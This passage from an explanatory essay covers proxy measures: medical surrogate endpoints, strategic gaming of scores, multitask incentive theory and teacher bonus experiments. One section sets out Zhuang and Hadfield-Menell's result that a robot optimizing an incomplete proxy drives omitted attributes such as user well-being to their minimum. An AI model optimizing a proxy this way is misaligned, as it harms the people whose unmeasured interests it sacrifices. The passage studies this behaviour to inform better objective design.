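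- at every value of the measure, treated people do at least as well as untreated people, so μ₁(m) ≥ μ₀(m);
- for every threshold, at least as large a share of treated as of untreated people have a measure above it.

To see why these conditions are enough, we can change the untreated group into the treated group in two steps. First, we keep everyone's measure the same but replace the untreated average outcome at each value, μ₀(m), with the treated one, μ₁(m). This can't make the overall average worse, because of the second condition. Then we shift the measures upwards to match the treated group. This can't make the average worse either, because of the first and third conditions. The treated group's average outcome is therefore at least as good as the untreated group's.

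The third condition requires more than a rise in the average. A drug that raises M greatly in half the patients and lowers it slightly in the rest may improve the average but still fail the condition. The toxic drug from earlier fails the second condition, because its direct effect leaves treated people 0.8 worse off than untreated people with the same M.

A researcher can check all three conditions without knowing whether M causes G, but she needs data on both, and the reason for using a surrogate is to avoid collecting data on G. Hsiao and colleagues point out that she can check the conditions only in an earlier study that measured both, and must then assume that μ₁ and μ₀ are the same in the new study. That is a strong assumption if the new study tests a different drug, which may have a direct effect that the old one lacked.

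The conditions are also stricter than necessary, so a surrogate can fail one of them without any patient coming to harm. In 2020, Yin and colleagues found testable conditions for the simplest kind of data, in which both the measure and the outcome are yes-or-no. *A Distributionally Robust Framework for Safe and Generalizable Utilization of Surrogate Markers* (2026) calls these conditions "sufficient and almost necessary". *A Functional-Class Meta-Analytic Framework for Quantifying Surrogate Resilience* (2026) notes that the result doesn't cover other kinds of data.

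Hsiao and colleagues therefore ask how different the new study would have to be before the treatment did harm. They generate many versions of μ₁ and μ₀ within a set distance of the old ones, combine each with the measures from the new study, and count how often the treatment makes patients worse off. For example, suppose that in the old study patients with M = m had an average outcome of 0.5m in both groups, and that the new drug raises M by 1, so the predicted benefit is 0.5. The drug would do net harm only if its patients did more than 0.5 worse than the old study suggests at each value of M. The calculation doesn't show whether that is realistic, but a doctor may know enough about the drug to judge.

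VanderWeele also suggested relying on background knowledge. MacCormick, Czanner and Faragher (2015) list his questions in *Developing retinal biomarkers of neurological disease*: might the treatment have a harmful direct effect, might confounding explain the correlation, and might the treatment change M in the wrong people? If the answer to each is "probably not", the surrogate is more trustworthy. MacCormick and colleagues accept that this is subjective. Before CAST, many cardiologists would probably have given reassuring answers about flecainide. Statisticians can also compare a treatment's effects on M and G across many past trials, without guessing at the mechanism.

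### LDL cholesterol and the evidence from genes

Low-density lipoprotein (LDL) particles carry cholesterol in the blood. They can get stuck in artery walls and build up into deposits that block the arteries. Doctors usually measure LDL cholesterol, the amount of cholesterol in these particles. Lower is better, so lowering LDL cholesterol corresponds to raising M.

People with high LDL cholesterol have more heart attacks, but they may also eat worse, exercise less and have less money. Mendelian randomization is a way to avoid such confounding. A child inherits one of each parent's two copies of a gene, chosen at random. If one version of a gene lowers LDL cholesterol and does nothing else relevant, inheriting it is like being randomly assigned at conception to the treatment group of a trial.

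If the variant changes M by a, and one unit of M changes G by b, the variant changes G by a × b. Dividing its effect on G by its effect on M gives b:

b = (effect of variant on G) / (effect of variant on M).

Suppose a variant improves M by 0.5 and, through M, improves G by 0.25. Then b is 0.25/0.5 = 0.5. But if the variant also improves G by 0.1 in some other way, the total improvement in G is 0.35, and the same division gives 0.7, which is too high. So direct effects mislead geneticists as well as drug companies. Here, a helpful direct effect makes the measure look more important than it is.

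One way to detect the error is to compare b across many genes. If variants affect G only through M, b should be about the same for each gene, whereas direct effects would probably differ from gene to gene. Ference, Ginsberg and colleagues (2017), in *Low-density lipoproteins cause atherosclerotic cardiovascular disease*, report that variants in more than 50 genes lower both LDL cholesterol and the risk of heart disease, and that the reduction in risk per unit of LDL is remarkably similar across them. They argue that so many unrelated biological pathways are unlikely to all have side effects of the same direction and size.

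Trials of treatments that lower LDL cholesterol also fit the model where M causes Q. HealthDay (2016) describes an analysis by Marc Sabatine, a cardiologist in Boston, and his colleagues that combined 49 trials with, according to Newswise, 312,175 participants. For each 1 mmol/L reduction in LDL, the risk of heart attacks and similar events fell by 23% with statins and by 25% with other treatments. The other treatments included diet, a drug called ezetimibe, drugs that bind bile acids in the gut and an operation that bypasses part of the intestine. Surgery and tablets presumably have very different side effects, so the similar reductions in risk suggest that most of the benefit comes from lowering LDL itself.

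Ference and colleagues add two conditions. The treatment must not have harmful effects elsewhere, which is the familiar requirement about c, and it must reduce the number of LDL particles, not just the cholesterol in them. The two usually fall together, but not always. People with diabetes, for instance, often have many small particles with little cholesterol in each. The particles do the damage, so the cholesterol figure is a stand-in for the cause. A treatment that removed cholesterol from the particles without reducing their number would improve the blood test result more than the patient's health.

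### HDL cholesterol

High-density lipoprotein (HDL) is another kind of cholesterol-carrying particle, often called "good cholesterol". People with more HDL cholesterol have fewer heart attacks. For years this correlation looked about as promising as the one for LDL, and drug companies developed several drugs to raise HDL.

A large genetic study, *Plasma HDL cholesterol and risk of myocardial infarction*, tested whether the relation is causal, first with a variant of one gene (*LIPG*) and then with a score that combined several variants. *CANHEART*, an article on HDL and heart disease, gives the results as odds ratios for a heart attack, where 1 means no difference and 0.62, for instance, means that the odds are 38% lower:

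| Increase of one standard deviation in | Odds ratio from ordinary comparisons | Odds ratio from genetic scores |
|---|---|---|
| LDL cholesterol | 1.54 | 2.13 |
| HDL cholesterol | 0.62 | 0.93 |

The genetic estimate for LDL is larger than the ordinary one, perhaps because genes act over a lifetime and, as Ference and colleagues report, the effect of LDL grows with the length of exposure. For HDL, most of the apparent benefit disappears in the genetic estimate. That estimate, 0.93, has a 95% interval of 0.68 to 1.26, so a moderate benefit is still possible, but not one as large as the ordinary comparisons suggest. People with the *LIPG* variant have high HDL cholesterol and should have had 13% fewer heart attacks if HDL were protective, but their odds ratio was 0.99.

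Trials of drugs that raise HDL cholesterol were mostly disappointing too, and one was disastrous. *Effects of Torcetrapib in Patients at High Risk for Coronary Events* (Barter, Caulfield and colleagues, 2007) describes a trial in which 15,067 patients received either torcetrapib with a statin or the statin alone. After a year on torcetrapib, patients' HDL cholesterol had risen by 72.1% and their LDL had fallen by 24.9%. But cardiovascular events were 25% more frequent than with the statin alone, and deaths from any cause were 58% more frequent. The investigators stopped the trial early.

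If HDL cholesterol had no effect on heart disease, torcetrapib should still have helped by lowering LDL cholesterol. Suppose patients began with LDL cholesterol of 2 mmol/L. Lowering it by a quarter, or 0.5 mmol/L, should have reduced events by about 12%, given a 23% reduction per mmol/L. Since events instead rose by 25%, the drug's other effects must have raised their rate by more than 40%. Evidence from dozens of genes and trials shows that LDL cholesterol causes heart disease, but that did not guarantee that a drug that lowered it would benefit patients.

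Nobody knows for certain what the other effects were. Torcetrapib raised blood pressure and the level of aldosterone, a hormone that makes the body retain salt. The American College of Cardiology's *ILLUMINATE Presented at AHA 2007* (2010) reports that patients whose blood pressure rose more were less likely to die than those whose blood pressure rose less, even though the rise in blood pressure had seemed the obvious cause of harm. Barter and colleagues also could not rule out harm from blocking a protein called CETP, which is how the drug raises HDL.

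The case against HDL isn't closed. Many gene variants affect several blood fats at once, so the effect of a variant on heart disease may come through any of them. Burgess, Freitag and colleagues (2014), in *Using Multivariable Mendelian Randomization to Disentangle the Causal Effects of Lipid Fractions*, dealt with this by estimating the three effects together, in effect fitting

effect on disease = b₁ × (effect on LDL) + b₂ × (effect on HDL) + b₃ × (effect on triglycerides)

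across 185 variants. Their results suggested that HDL may be protective after all, separately from LDL and triglycerides (another blood fat).

Evidence from single genes is conflicting. According to *HDL Is Not Dead Yet*, a 2022 review, a rare variant that raises HDL cholesterol by impairing one receptor is associated with more heart disease, and some variants that lower HDL cholesterol don't increase the risk. However, two common variants that raise HDL by reducing CETP activity are associated with less heart disease. These two are weaker evidence for a benefit from HDL than they seem, because they may also lower LDL, as the CETP-blocking drug torcetrapib did.

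If HDL cholesterol had a single effect on the heart, genetic variants that raised it by the same amount should change the risk by about the same amount, as those for LDL do. They don't, perhaps because the total combines particles that do different things. *Quo Vadis after AEGIS*, a 2025 review, describes genetic studies in which more cholesterol in medium-sized HDL particles was associated with a lower risk, and more in larger particles with a higher risk. A drug that raised the total by making particles larger could then do harm, and one that added medium-sized particles could help, even though a standard blood test would show the same increase in HDL cholesterol.

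### People who change their own scores

In these examples, doctors change their patients' measures, but borrowers, job applicants and students often change their own because a bank, employer or university uses them to make decisions. Computer scientists study this as strategic classification. An institution announces how it will score people from their features, meaning the facts about them used in the score. People then change their features when a better score is worth the money or effort.

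If a feature causes the outcome, people who improve that feature to raise their scores also improve the outcome. *Strategic Classification* (2016), by Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, instead treated the changes people make to raise their scores as gaming, which alters the features but not the outcome. The institution's task was to classify people accurately despite the gaming.

Suppose a lender scores applicants on their savings and their spelling, because both predict whether people repay. Each point of score is worth 1 to an applicant. If feature i has a weight of wᵢ in the score, and changing it by x costs ½kᵢx², the applicant changes it by wᵢ/kᵢ, by the same reasoning as for the pupil choosing between study and leaked answers. If one unit of feature i improves repayment by bᵢ, the total improvement is

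b₁w₁/k₁ + b₂w₂/k₂.

Suppose the score gives savings and spelling a weight of 1 each. Savings are hard to build up, so k₁ = 4, while a spellchecker is easy to use, so k₂ = 1. Savings help people repay (b₁ = 1) and spelling doesn't (b₂ = 0). Applicants raise their savings by 0.25 and their spelling by 1. Their scores rise by 1.25 and their repayment by 0.25, a fifth as much.

The lender could drop spelling and double the weight on savings. Applicants would then raise their savings by 0.5, and repayment would improve by 0.5. But spelling may have helped predict repayment among applicants who don't change their behavior in response to the score, so the new score might be less accurate for them.

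A feature can encourage improvement without causing the outcome, provided that the most rewarding way to change it is useful. Kleinberg and Raghavan studied this in *How Do Classifiers Induce Agents to Invest Effort Strategically?* (2019). In their model, people divide a limited amount of effort among several activities, and the institution sees only the resulting features. They use the example of a student who can study or cheat.

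Suppose an hour of study adds 2 points to a student's exam mark and 2 to her coursework mark. An hour of preparing to cheat in the exam adds 3 points to the exam mark alone, and an hour of copying coursework adds 3 to the coursework mark alone. If only the exam counts, she cheats, because cheating earns more per hour than study. If both count equally, study earns 4 points an hour and either kind of cheating still earns 3, so she studies. Neither mark causes her to know more. Counting coursework helps because study raises both marks, while each kind of cheating raises only one.

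Adjusting the weights doesn't always work. If each kind of cheating earned 5 points an hour, no choice of weights would make study the best option. A more complicated formula wouldn't help either. Kleinberg and Raghavan proved that, under their assumptions, if any scoring rule that never penalizes a better mark can induce a particular kind of effort, a weighted sum can too. The teacher would have to make cheating harder instead.

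Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that the institution knows how much each activity adds to each feature. The lender likewise needed to know that savings help people repay and spelling doesn't. Miller, Milli and Hardt showed in *Strategic Classification is Causal Modeling in Disguise* (2020) that this kind of knowledge is unavoidable. They call a change in features improvement if it improves the outcome and gaming if it doesn't. They prove that any general method for designing rules that encourage improvement could also be used to work out the direction of causation.

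Suppose a lender looks at one feature that borrowers can change. The feature causes repayment if and only if some rule the lender could adopt would make borrowers change it and repay more as a result. So a method that always found such a rule when one existed would distinguish causes from mere correlates, which can't be done from correlations alone.

The result applies to an institution that has only past records of people's features and outcomes. *Causal Strategic Linear Regression* (Shavit, Edelman and Axelrod, 2020) instead lets the institution try a series of rules and observe how people respond. The lender could reward savings one year and spelling the next. If repayment improves only in the first year, she learns that savings affect repayment and spelling doesn't. Under the paper's assumptions, which include linear effects, she can use such experiments to find a rule that encourages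 real improvement.

Bechavod, Ligett and colleagues reached a similar conclusion in *Gaming Helps!* (2021). When applicants improve their spelling just to raise their scores, spelling stops predicting repayment. A lender who keeps updating her rule on new data will notice this and gradually shift the weight to features that affect repayment. Early applicants still spend effort on useless changes, though, and the lender learns nothing until their loans fall due.

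*Strategic Instrumental Variable Regression* (2022), by Harris, Ngo and colleagues, uses a change in the scoring rule almost exactly as genetic studies use a gene variant. The change alters people's features for reasons unrelated to their background, so the lender can estimate the effect of savings by dividing the change in repayment by the change in savings. As with genes, the estimate is right only if the rule affects repayment only through the features. If a higher score also brings a larger loan, which is harder to repay, the new rule affects repayment directly, and the lender could conclude that saving money makes people worse borrowers.

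## Qualities that help or compete with each other

The calculation for the lender assumed that saving money makes it neither easier nor harder to spell well. In many jobs, though, the tasks are complements or substitutes, so doing more of one makes another easier or harder.

The standard economic model of this is in Holmstrom and Milgrom's *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991). Their main example is a dispute over paying teachers by their pupils' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to neglect curiosity, creative thinking and writing in favour of the basic skills that standardized tests cover.

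### How pay for one task changes effort on another

Suppose a teacher chooses how much effort to put into basic skills, t₁, and into higher-order thinking, t₂. Her cost, C(t₁, t₂), includes tiredness and lost evenings, minus whatever she enjoys about the work. The school can measure only t₁ and pays her p per unit of it, so she maximizes

p t₁ − C(t₁, t₂).

Let C₁ be the cost of a little more t₁, per unit, and C₂ the same for t₂. She adds effort on each task until a little more would cost her as much as it pays:

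C₁ = p and C₂ = 0.

She still does some unpaid work under the second condition. Holmstrom and Milgrom assume that people enjoy working up to a point, so she teaches higher-order thinking until more of it would be a burden.

If the school raises p slightly, she adjusts both efforts until the two conditions hold again. Let t₁′ and t₂′ be the changes in her efforts per unit of extra pay. C₁₁ is how fast C₁ rises with t₁, C₂₂ is how fast C₂ rises with t₂, and C₁₂ is how fast the cost of more t₂ rises with t₁. Then

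C₁₁t₁′ + C₁₂t₂′ = 1

C₁₂t₁′ + C₂₂t₂′ = 0.

Solving these two equations means inverting the table of second derivatives, which is also how Holmstrom and Milgrom state the result for any number of tasks. With two tasks it gives

t₁′ = C₂₂/(C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²)

t₂′ = −C₁₂/(C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂²).

The cost function must be convex, meaning that it curves upwards in every direction, and this makes C₁₁C₂₂ − C₁₂² positive. The sign of t₂′ is therefore the opposite of the sign of C₁₂. With C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, the responses are:

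| C₁₂ | Change in measured effort, t₁′ | Change in unmeasured effort, t₂′ |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 (complements) | +1.33 | +0.67 |
| 0 | +1.00 | 0 |
| 0.5 (substitutes) | +1.33 | −0.67 |

Effort on the measured task rises by the same amount whether the tasks are complements or substitutes. If they are complements, doing more of one makes the other easier, so the teacher does more of both. If they are substitutes, she cuts back on higher-order thinking, which makes basic skills easier to teach. A school couldn't tell from a large improvement in test scores which had happened.

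The formula also requires both efforts to be positive. Suppose the teacher's cost is

C = ½t₁² + ½t₂² + 0.5t₁t₂ − t₁ − t₂,

where the last two terms are her enjoyment of the work. With no bonus, she puts 0.67 into each task. A bonus of 0.5 changes this to 1.33 for basic skills and 0.33 for higher-order thinking, and a bonus of 1 changes it to 2 and zero. A larger bonus can't reduce t₂ any further, so from then on the spillover is zero, but only because she has already stopped teaching higher-order thinking.

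Paying for some tasks draws effort away from unpaid ones when the tasks are substitutes, but not when they are complements. In a survey of research on incentives, Prendergast (1999) described multitasking in terms of the first case. The emphasis on substitutes is understandable, since Holmstrom and Milgrom spend most of their paper on the case where cost depends only on total effort, t₁ + t₂. The tasks are then perfect substitutes. Because a unit of effort costs the same on either task, even a tiny bonus for basic skills makes a teacher who cares only about her pay and effort abandon higher-order thinking.

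The same two tasks may be substitutes over a day but complements over a year. A teacher can't drill arithmetic and lead a discussion at the same time. But if the drills teach her to notice what a pupil has misunderstood, she will probably find later discussions easier to lead. Only experiments in which workers are paid for one task and measured on the other can settle which effect is larger in a particular job.

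### How much to pay for the measured task

Holmstrom and Milgrom also work out what the school should pay. Let B₁ and B₂ be the value to the school of a little more t₁ and t₂, per unit. Test scores depend partly on luck, so a bonus makes the teacher's income uncertain. Let σ² be the variance of that luck and r her dislike of risk. The best bonus is

p = (B₁ − B₂C₁₂/C₂₂) / (1 + rσ²(C₁₁ − C₁₂²/C₂₂)).

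The numerator is the full benefit of one more unit of t₁. A bonus that raises t₁ by one unit also changes t₂ by −C₁₂/C₂₂, and each unit of t₂ is worth B₂. The denominator grows when luck matters more or the teacher dislikes risk more, so both are reasons to pay a smaller bonus.

If B₁, B₂, C₁₁, C₂₂ and rσ² all equal 1, the best bonus is 0.86 when C₁₂ is −0.5, 0.50 when it is zero and 0.29 when it is 0.5. Holmstrom and Milgrom conclude that the case for rewarding basic skills is stronger when the two kinds of teaching are complements in the teacher's costs.

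If basic skills and higher-order thinking are substitutes and higher-order thinking is worth three times as much, the formula gives a bonus of −0.29, so the school should pay the teacher less when scores rise. But she could then lower the scores without any effort, for example by telling pupils to leave questions blank. The best bonus in practice is therefore zero, even if the test measures basic skills perfectly.

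### Easier to do together, or worth more together

C₁₂ measures whether teaching one subject makes the other easier or harder to teach. Two subjects can also have complementarity in results, since a child who reads well learns more from a science lesson. This doesn't make science any easier to teach, and a teacher whose bonus depends only on reading gets nothing for better science results, so it doesn't affect how she divides her effort. As Holmstrom and Milgrom point out, the optimal bonus depends on how the tasks interact in C, while B enters only through the value of a little more effort on each task.

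The pupils may benefit anyway. Let t₁ now be effort on reading and t₂ effort on science, and suppose the science that pupils learn is

Q = t₂(1 + t₁).

If the cost function is the same as before but C₁₂ = 0.1, the tasks compete only slightly. With no bonus for reading, both efforts are 0.91 and Q is 1.74. With a bonus of 1, the teacher's effort on reading rises to 1.92 and her effort on science falls to 0.81, but her pupils learn more science, with Q rising to 2.36.

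Q peaks at about 3.03 when the bonus is near 3.6, then falls to zero at a bonus of 9, where she stops teaching science. If C₁₂ is 0.5, Q falls from the start.

In general, a small increase in the bonus raises Q if

Q₁/Q₂ > C₁₂/C₂₂,

where Q₁ and Q₂ are how fast Q rises with t₁ and t₂. The left side compares how much a unit of each effort helps science, and the right side is how much effort on science she gives up per extra unit on reading. With no bonus, the left side is 0.48 when C₁₂ is 0.1, so Q rises. When C₁₂ is 0.5, the left side is only 0.40, so Q falls.

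Strong complementarity in results can even be a reason not to reward the measured quality at all. Holmstrom and Milgrom consider a builder remodelling a house. The owner can measure whether he finishes on time, but not his courtesy, attention to detail or quality of advice. They assume that the job is worthless if he puts no effort into these, and that he cares only about his total effort, not how he divides it. Any bonus for finishing on time then makes him ignore everything else, so the owner should pay a fixed price, even if the builder doesn't mind risk.

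Holmstrom and Milgrom use this to explain why home remodelling contracts seldom include clauses that reward finishing on time. Such clauses are common in commercial construction, where buyers can specify and check quality more easily. Another possible reason they mention is that homeowners often change the design partway through, which would cancel the clause.

### Agents with their own reasons to care

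Effort on an unmeasured task also depends on how much the agent cares about it. Suppose the school hires a teacher who enjoys teaching higher-order thinking twice as much as the ordinary teacher does, so the last term of her cost is −2t₂, while C₁₂ is still 0.5. Without a bonus, she puts 2 units into higher-order thinking and nothing into basic skills. With a bonus of 1, she puts 1.33 into each, whereas the ordinary teacher puts everything into basic skills.

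The bonus still reduces effort on higher-order thinking by 0.67 per unit of pay, so the spillover remains harmful. But this teacher starts from a higher level, and the bonus corrects her neglect of basic skills.

Two recent papers apply this idea to companies. Chaigneau (2026), in *Misaligned Agents*, argues that firms do best to hire managers who favour whatever is hard to measure, then tie their pay closely to what is easy to measure. This could explain why some firms committed to environmental and social goals hire chief executives who share those goals but tie little of their pay to them. *The Value of Non-Value-Maximizing Managers* (2026) adds that a large bonus for profit doesn't necessarily mean a manager cares only about profit, because the firm may be using the bonus to counteract other motives.

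Ownership can have a similar effect. Holmstrom and Milgrom compare fast-food franchisees, who own their restaurants and pay royalties of at most 10% of sales, with the managers of company-owned restaurants, who typically receive no explicit bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee loses money if her kitchen decays and falls in value, so she has a reason to maintain it even if she gains a lot from sales. A manager with a large sales bonus would have much less reason to maintain the kitchen. The pay difference fits the model, although people who buy a franchise may also differ from people who choose a salary.

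*The Provision of High-powered Incentives under Multitasking* (Daido and Murooka, 2022) describes a less obvious benefit, which arises even when the tasks are substitutes. Suppose a saleswoman can spend time selling or attending local community events. Only she knows whether the events will help the company, and they need the company's support to succeed.

If her sales bonus is small, she may attend events just for fun, so her attendance isn't evidence that they are worth supporting. If the bonus is large, she attends only when the events are valuable enough to justify losing it. The company can then infer that the events she attends are valuable and add its own support. A large sales bonus can therefore help worthwhile events while reducing attendance at the others. This effect depends on the company seeing how she spends her time, even though it can't write that into her contract.

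### The theorem on omitted attributes

The robot in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model has none of these reasons to preserve what its proxy objective omits. It doesn't get tired or enjoy its work, so it is constrained only by the limits of what is possible. Their first theorem is that every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. This assumes that increasing any included attribute raises the proxy and that the robot eventually settles at one state.

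But the attributes compete because they share a budget, since the constraint function, C, rises with every attribute. This differs from the competition that a positive C₁₂ creates. In the content platform example, the squares of four attributes can add up to at most 100, so the attributes do not interact in C. A teacher with such a cost function would leave t₂ unchanged when her bonus rose, because she could work more in total. The robot has a fixed budget, so it can always get more revenue by reducing diversity.

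The second theorem, on overall loss, also needs assumptions about what people value. To say when the loss occurs, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained from a small increase in it, divided by the budget that the increase uses. On the platform, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). At the start, revenue and engagement quality are at 1, with a sensitivity of 0.5, while diversity and well-being are at 7, with a sensitivity of about 0.07. Utility rose at first, from 16 to 20, because the robot was moving resources to the attributes where they added more utility. When all four attributes are at 5, their sensitivities are equal, and any further shift reduces utility.

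One remedy is to forbid the robot to change the omitted attributes. This prevents all of the harm, and every gain in the proxy is then a real gain, provided that the proxy values the included attributes as people do. But in the platform's case it also prevents all of the benefit, because with diversity and well-being held at 7, neither revenue nor engagement quality can rise above 1 without the other falling.

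Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that repeatedly changing the proxy works better. At each stage, the designers include only the most and the least sensitive attributes and hold the rest fixed. On the platform, they could start with revenue and diversity. Revenue would rise from 1 to 5 and diversity would fall from 7 to 5, raising utility from 16 to 18. Doing the same with engagement quality and well-being would raise utility to 20, the highest possible. But the designers would have to score diversity and well-being, which the original proxy left out because they are hard to measure.

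### When an omitted quality helps the measure

The theorem does not apply when an omitted quality helps the measure, as with the delivery firm and its vans. Suppose a platform has only two attributes, revenue (M) and the well-being of its users (Q), and that happier users stay longer and see more advertisements. Well-being also costs money, since someone has to remove abusive posts. Let the possible states be those where

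M² − MQ + Q² ≤ 75.

Raising Q makes the left side smaller as long as Q is less than half of M, which leaves room for more revenue. Beyond that point, raising Q leaves less room. Revenue can reach only 8.66 when Q is zero, and the platform can reach the maximum of 10 only when Q is 5.

Whether maximizing revenue helps or harms well-being now depends on where the platform starts. If it starts with a revenue of 8.66 and no well-being, a robot that maximizes revenue raises well-being to 5. If it starts with a revenue of 5 and well-being at 10, the same robot lowers well-being to 5. If people's utility is the sum of revenue and well-being, it rises from 8.66 to 15 in the first case. In the second, utility starts and ends at 15, though it can reach 17.3 on the way, when revenue and well-being are both 8.66.

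A natural defence of the theorem is that resources are ultimately finite, a point Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell make when they discuss their second theorem. Anyone who keeps raising some attributes without lowering others eventually reaches the limits of what is possible, and further gains then require losses elsewhere. For example, a firm may be able to improve several things at once until it runs out of waste to cut.

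This defence shows that trade-offs must occur at the limit, but not that every omitted quality ends at its minimum. At a revenue of 10, the platform has used its whole budget, and well-being is still at 5. The finite budget explains why well-being stops at 5, below the 8.66 that would be best for people.

The defence is more convincing when many qualities are omitted, because the theorem's swap works if just one of them does nothing for the measure. If well-being brings in revenue and diversity doesn't, the robot will maintain well-being but reduce diversity to its minimum. Even a quality that depends on the measure can be neglected if time is the scarce resource, as with the agent in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* that stays at its instrumental goal.

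### The angle between the measure and the goal

Even when doing one task doesn't make another harder or easier, pay based on a measure can be wasted if it rewards the wrong actions. Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, describes a performance measure by two numbers, its distortion and its risk. The term rσ² in Holmstrom and Milgrom's formula accounts for risk. Gibbons (2001), in *Incentives Between Firms (and Within)*, explains distortion in terms of the angle between two lists of numbers.

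Suppose a worker can take two actions, a₁ and a₂, and that, apart from luck, the goal and the measure are

G = f₁a₁ + f₂a₂

M = g₁a₁ + g₂a₂.

The employer pays b per unit of M, and the actions cost the worker ½a₁² + ½a₂². He chooses a₁ = bg₁ and a₂ = bg₂, so the pay raises the goal by

b(f₁g₁ + f₂g₂).

The sum in brackets is the inner product of f and g, as in the formula for a small step of gradient training. If f and g are arrows with an angle θ between them, and |f| and |g| are their lengths, the bonus that maximizes the goal minus the worker's cost is

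b = (|f|/|g|) cos θ.

The lengths affect only the size of the bonus. If the employer counts output in half-dozens instead of dozens, g doubles and b halves, but the worker does the same things. The angle determines how useful the measure can be. With the best b, the employer and worker together get cos²θ of the net benefit that a perfect measure would give them, which is all of it at 0° and none at 90°.

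Gibbons gives the example of Sears, an American retailer that paid the mechanics in its car-repair shops based on repair profits. Mechanics misled customers into authorizing unnecessary work, and Sears abolished the scheme in 1992. Let a₁ be useful repairs and a₂ unnecessary ones. Suppose both add equally to recorded profit, so g = (1, 1), but only useful repairs have real value, so f = (1, 0). The angle between f and g is 45°, the best bonus is 0.5, and the scheme achieves half of the possible benefit.

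If Sears checked the work and gave mechanics only half the credit for an unnecessary repair, g would be (1, 0.5), the angle would fall to about 27°, and the share would rise to 80%. Unnecessary repairs also drive customers away, so f₂ was probably negative and the original scheme was probably worse than calculated here.

Gibbons and Kaplan (2015), in *Formal Measures in Informal Management*, note that a firm could also tie pay to an additional measure. If inspectors counted unnecessary repairs separately, the firm could reward only useful work by combining a bonus for profit with an equal penalty for each unnecessary repair. However, they argue that even a seemingly perfect measure from outside can work less well than an inferior one that the people involved developed themselves.

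The angle differs from the correlation between the measure and the goal. According to Gibbons, Baker used the model to argue against judging a measure by that correlation. A company's earnings and share price may correlate strongly because both rise in a boom and fall in a recession. But earnings reflect only short-term decisions, while the share price also reflects long-term ones. A manager whose bonus depends on earnings might cut research that would have made money years later.

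Gibbons also notes that this cost function rules out actions that compete for the worker's attention, so the angle alone can mislead when they do. Suppose the school's goal is higher-order thinking and its measure is basic skills, so f = (0, 1) and g = (1, 0). Judged by the 90° angle alone, a bonus for basic skills would have no effect on the goal. But with C₁₁ = C₂₂ = 1, each unit of pay raises effort on higher-order thinking by 0.67 when C₁₂ is −0.5 and lowers it by 0.67 when C₁₂ is 0.5.

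As with training methods that rescale each step, the correction is to compare f with the change in effort that the bonus actually produces, rather than with g. The angle is then about 63° if the two kinds of teaching are complements and 117° if they are substitutes.

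## Experiments that paid for one task and measured others

An employer can measure a spillover directly by offering a random half of her staff a bonus for one result, then measuring a second result that carries no bonus for all of them. Apart from chance, any difference between the two halves on the second result comes from the bonus.

### Teacher bonuses in Andhra Pradesh

Muralidharan and Sundararaman (2011), in *Teacher Performance Pay*, tested bonuses of the kind Holmstrom and Milgrom had discussed. Their experiment covered 300 government primary schools in rural Andhra Pradesh, a state in southern India. In 100 schools, each teacher could earn a bonus for her own pupils' improvement in mathematics and Telugu, the local language. In another 100, all the teachers in a school earned the same bonus for the school's average improvement. The remaining 100 offered no bonus.

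In the first year, the bonus was 500 rupees for each percentage point of improvement in average scores beyond the first five. A gain of 12 points was therefore worth 3,500 rupees, a little under half of a typical monthly salary. The average bonus was about 3% of annual pay. One teacher usually taught every subject to a class, so she could easily have moved time from science to arithmetic.

The table gives the improvement over schools without bonuses, in standard deviations of pupils' scores. The five-year results come from *Long-Term Effects of Teacher Performance Pay* (Muralidharan, 2011) and apply to pupils who spent all of primary school under the individual bonuses.

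| Subject | Bonus? | Two years, both schemes | Five years, individual bonuses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | Yes | 0.27 | 0.54 |
| Language | Yes | 0.17 | 0.35 |
| Science | No | 0.11 | 0.52 |
| Social studies | No | 0.18 | 0.30 |

Science and social studies scores improved even though teachers had little reason to prepare pupils for those tests. In the first year, schools heard about the tests only a week in advance, and in the second year they knew the results would not affect the bonuses.

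Teachers could have raised the rewarded scores by drilling pupils on old questions, so Muralidharan and Sundararaman compared different kinds of question. About 30% were "conceptual", meaning they tested a skill in a way pupils wouldn't have seen in their textbooks. Pupils in bonus schools improved on these about as much as on standard exercises. After two years they scored 3.9 percentage points higher on new questions and 4.3 points higher on questions from an earlier test, and the gap between those two gains could easily be due to chance.

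Better test-taking technique may explain part of the gain in language. In the second year, bonus schools did 4.2 points better on multiple-choice language questions and 2.7 points better on other language questions, and the gap between these two gains was statistically significant. In mathematics, the gain was slightly larger on questions that weren't multiple-choice.

The results could also be misleading if bonuses led weaker pupils to miss the final tests. To discourage this, the first-year formula counted an absent pupil as having made no progress, and the second-year formula counted her as having lost five points. About a fifth of pupils left the sample within two years, but the share was similar with and without bonuses, and so were the earlier scores of those who left. The five-year comparison depends more on the assumption that bonuses did not affect which pupils left, because it includes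 only those who stayed throughout.

After two years, scores in the rewarded subjects were 0.28 standard deviations higher under individual bonuses and 0.15 higher under group bonuses, although the evidence for a difference is fairly weak (p = 0.057). One might expect a difference because a teacher earns less for improving her own class's scores under the group scheme. In a school with three equal classes, raising her class's average by three points raises the school's average by one. Above the threshold, she earns 1,500 rupees for this under the individual scheme but 500 under the group scheme. Her colleagues also earn 500 each, so they might encourage her to work harder, but this doesn't seem to have made up for the weaker incentive.

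### Harder teaching or better reading?

The benefit to science could have come from a shared cause, if the bonus made teachers work harder in general and pupils learned more in every subject as a result. Or pupils who read and calculated better may have learned more from the same science lessons, as in the earlier example of complementarity in results.

Observers who visited without warning found no significant difference in attendance or teaching. Teachers were absent 25% of the time in bonus schools and 23% in the others, and observers saw 42% and 43% actively teaching. But the visits took place during school hours and mostly well before the exams. In interviews, teachers described bigger differences:

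| Activity that teachers reported | Bonus schools | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| Any special preparation for the final tests | 64% | 32% |
| Extra classwork | 47% | 23% |
| Extra homework | 42% | 20% |
| Practice tests | 30% | 14% |
| Extra attention to weaker pupils | 20% | 7% |
| Classes outside school hours | 16% | 5% |

These activities could help with every subject, particularly if teachers included science in the extra work. The bonuses also had a larger effect for teachers with more education and training, even though such teachers did not get better results without a bonus. This suggests that the bonus led teachers to use skills they already had, which fits a shared cause.

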